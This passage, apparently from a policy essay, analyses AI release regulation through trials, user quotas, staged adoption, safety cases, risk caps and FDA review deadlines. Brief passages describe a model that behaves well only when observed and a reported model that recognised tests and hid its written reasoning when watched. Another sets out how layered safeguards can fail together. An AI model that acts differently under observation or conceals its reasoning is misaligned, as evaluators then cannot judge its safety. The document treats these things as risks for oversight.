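| 10,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The best trial has 2,500 users, even though it has only an even chance of teaching anyone anything.

Economists usually prefer to correct such problems with taxes or liability. Guerreiro and colleagues show that these tools work if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. Suppose they disagree about a release that is worth 50 to the developer and might cause harm of 1,000. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 10 percent, so it expects harm of 100 and wants to stop the release. The developer puts it at 1 percent, expects to pay damages of 10, and goes ahead.

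An upfront tax of 100 would stop this release, but a tax based on the regulator's estimates would not produce the right trial. An optimistic developer values the trial more because it expects better results. In the example above, a developer that expected the information to be worth 2 million would pay the tax and test on 10,000 users instead of 2,500. The regulator can't correct this by charging optimistic developers more, because it can't observe developers' beliefs and they would all claim to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

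A limit on the number of users avoids this difficulty because the regulator can calculate it from its own beliefs, without finding out what any developer thinks. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants at least as many users as the limit allows. Each therefore releases to exactly that number, which gives the regulator the trial it wants.

This result defines the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that is badly wrong will set the wrong limit. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator might run a smaller trial than the regulator wants, which a maximum can't prevent. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure of a race. It also compares the limit with a simple tax per user. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would work equally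 well, though such a tax is hardly different from a limit.

The procedure is feasible. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted "sandboxes", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers, since Britain introduced the idea in 2015. But their adoption doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

### What a limited trial can reveal

A trial is good at revealing harms that are common, visible and quick to appear. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 2,500 users has a 92 percent chance of including at least one case. If it affects one in a million, the chance is 0.25 percent, but full deployment to 100 million people would produce about 100 cases.

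Some harms stay hidden for other reasons than rarity:

- Vetted partners do not behave like criminals, so a trial says little about deliberate misuse.
- Effects on memory, skills or politics may take years to appear.
- Some harms require scale, such as many copies of a model making the same mistake in financial markets at once.
- A model that behaved well only while it was under observation could do so throughout a trial.
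- A single irreversible disaster during the trial would reveal the danger too late.

Guerreiro and colleagues allow for some of this by letting short-run harm differ from long-run harm and by letting uncertainty remain after the trial. Harm in their model grows with the square of an unknown effect, so expected harm is the square of the best estimate plus the remaining variance. If the regulator can accept expected harm of up to 4, and a trial leaves an estimate of 1 with a variance of 4, expected harm is 1² + 4 = 5, so the regulator should refuse the release even though the trial found little wrong.

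The value of a trial also depends on being able to end it. If a release is irreversible, the paper's rule simplifies to allowing it only if expected benefits already exceed expected harm. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's weights to be published faces this situation, unless the developer first offers the same model as a hosted service that it can withdraw.

A limited release can give defenders time to fix security flaws, as well as provide information about a model's risks. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, as an example of a trial to learn about risks. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, describes the same project as an effort to repair flaws that Mythos had found in important software. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, the head start for defenders may matter more than anything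 the trial reveals about the model.

### Opening some uses before others

A regulator can also limit what an AI model is used for. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that many sectors could adopt while society gradually learns whether it is dangerous. They find that adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the potential damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster. This is probably because the possible damage grows along with the benefits, so there is more to gain from learning first.

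In an invented example, a technology can be used in customer service and in running the power grid. Adopting it now brings a gain of 10 in each use, but if it is dangerous, adoption causes a loss of 50 in customer service and 1,000 in the grid. Adoption is therefore worthwhile in customer service when the probability of danger is below 20 percent and in the grid when it is below 1 percent. Suppose the probability starts at 15 percent and, if the technology is dangerous, the danger would be discovered in any given year with a probability of 50 percent. Customer service can start at once. After four years with no sign of danger, the probability is still 1.1 percent, so the grid has to wait for a fifth year.

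Without regulation, companies may adopt a technology across sectors in the wrong order, because the sectors where a failure most harms society are not always those where it most harms the adopter. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes tailored to each sector can correct this completely, while a uniform rule generally can't. If tailored taxes are impossible, a regulator can still raise welfare by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

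The argument for waiting depends on how society learns about the technology. In this model, society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. Guerreiro and colleagues review other economic work that assumes people learn only from use, in which case faster adoption can be justified if it is reversible. Researchers can keep studying an AI model's hidden flaws without customers, but they mostly can't study its effects on customers that way, so the case for waiting may differ from one harm to another.

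Restrictions on use also have to be enforceable. A company that hosts its model can refuse requests to control a power grid, although it will miss some. Once people have downloaded the weights and can run the model themselves, nobody can screen their requests.

### Free experiments up to a limit

Regulators may not know how quickly companies learn about the dangers, or what they have learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy that does best in the worst case. Their answer is a fixed tax combined with a hard quota, which lets a company experiment as it chooses up to the quota.

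The quota protects society when a company has only weak reason to think its technology is safe. Suppose the company gains 10 from another experiment if the technology is safe, but if it isn't, the company loses 10 and society as a whole loses 100. If the company thinks the technology is 51 percent likely to be safe, it expects to gain 0.2 and continues, while society expects to lose about 44. Under a tax that simply rises with the amount of research, the worst case is a company that learns nothing for a while and then receives just enough reassurance to keep going, whereas a quota limits the damage however the company learns.

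Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a quota should adapt as the regulator learns, because a fixed one would eventually stop useful work. An AI regulator might begin with a limit of 10,000 users and raise it as evidence accumulates. A policy designed for the worst case can be needlessly strict in ordinary cases. A quota on users also would not limit internal experiments, which would require a quota on computing power or on the use of new models in research.

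### Safety cases

A threshold may not stop a risky release when the evidence is poor, because a model that nobody can test properly can't be shown to have crossed it. A safety case addresses this by requiring the developer to argue that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers to use such arguments for their own decisions and regulators to use them to check compliance. A written argument lets others find its weak points, and the format is flexible enough to cover different systems.

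A developer might claim, for example, that criminals can't obtain useful help with cyberattacks because a filter, the model's own refusals and a monitoring system each stop 90 percent of attempts. If the three fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, but if the same trick defeats all three, one in ten does. Separate test scores for each safeguard would not show whether they fail independently, but a reviewer of the safety case can ask for evidence that they do.

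Evaluators judge a model partly by its behaviour in tests and partly by its written reasoning. Both kinds of evidence can become less reliable when the model knows it is being observed. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Under a rule requiring a convincing safety case, that uncertainty would have been a reason to refuse the release.

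Safety cases can also apply before release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends checkpoints where a project must present a safety case before moving to the next stage of development. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training continues, which would cover dangers that arise before a release review. Such a case can support firmer conclusions about containment, such as whether the training environment has internet access and who would notice an escape, than about the properties of the future model.

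### A cap on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project would go further and have independent assessors quantify each company's risk. Its example is a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. The proposal is attractive because it rewards anything that lowers risk. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient, and could advance quickly when they had a strong safety case.

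However, the cap applies to a company's estimated risk. Suppose assessors are equally likely to estimate a third of the true risk or three times it. A company with a true risk of 2.7 percent a month then passes half the time, with an estimate of 0.9 percent, and one with a true risk of 0.5 percent fails half the time, with an estimate of 1.5 percent. Assessors will have underestimated the risk of a disproportionate number of the companies that pass. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable than its simpler ones to an incompetent or malicious government.

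Even if the estimates are accurate, three companies that use their full monthly allowances for 30 months would together create about a 60 percent chance of disaster. The project judges that a system of safety cases and caps would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Nobody has measured this effect, because no such system exists.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a government caps monthly risk and sets a deadline for development, but it may be unable to keep both promises. The cap is 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined, and development may take at most 30 months, a year longer than at full speed. Without any progress in safety, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap permits, so safety research must halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, for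 a total of about 17 months.

That fits within 30 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If it were less than 57 percent as productive, no schedule could keep both promises. The developer could spend a year on safety research alone and then repeat its original development path, which works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Because the developer's computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

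Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of its value over five years. A government confident that safety research was as productive as assumed could choose a schedule with 7.5 months of initial research and a loss of 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses under a cap, as well as make the cap easier to keep.

If a government can't rule out low productivity, it has to decide in advance whether to cap risk and accept a later release, or fix the division of computing power and keep the release date but let the danger vary. A cap checked only when a company applies for release would neither limit the danger nor keep the date, since the developer could exceed it for months beforehand.

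### Deadlines for the regulator

Pressure to keep development on schedule can also become pressure on the people who review it. The best evidence on this comes from medicines. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies and, in return, committed it to target dates for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then clustered in the weeks before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

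| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

For example, if 2 percent of other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

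FDA staff argued in the same journal that the study's data contained errors, and they disputed its conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their analysis and defended the conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems, this time in a larger study. They suggested that deadlines cut short the final deliberations.

The evidence is observational, so the deadline may not be the cause. Drugs with doubtful safety may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably difficult cases too. The studies make it plausible that time pressure leads to false approvals, but they don't establish how many. They also don't show that fast reviews are bad in general, since a well-staffed agency may finish an easy case early.

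An AI regulator could face stronger pressure than the FDA. A drug does not automatically go on sale when the FDA misses a target date, but under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer may release its model if the government's evaluation is late. If the regulator in the example at the start of this section can refuse dangerous models but finishes only 60 percent of its reviews in time, and the other models are released untested, the risk among released models rises from 2.7 to 6.2 percent. It would rise further if developers of doubtful models learned to delay their reviews by supplying documents late.

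Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that an agency modelled on the FDA could work, because the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body and the industry would pressure it to give in. The variety of risks does make the deadline problem worse, because specialists in biology, computer security and loss of control would all have to finish within the same few weeks. But there are few applicants. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks that government assessors might be faster than a new industry of private ones.

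If a release is automatically approved when the review period ends, the developer has a reason to delay, but if it is automatically refused, an understaffed or hostile agency can block a safe model by doing nothing. The rules could instead pause the review period while the regulator waits for the developer's evidence, and allow only a limited, reversible release if the regulator itself misses the deadline.
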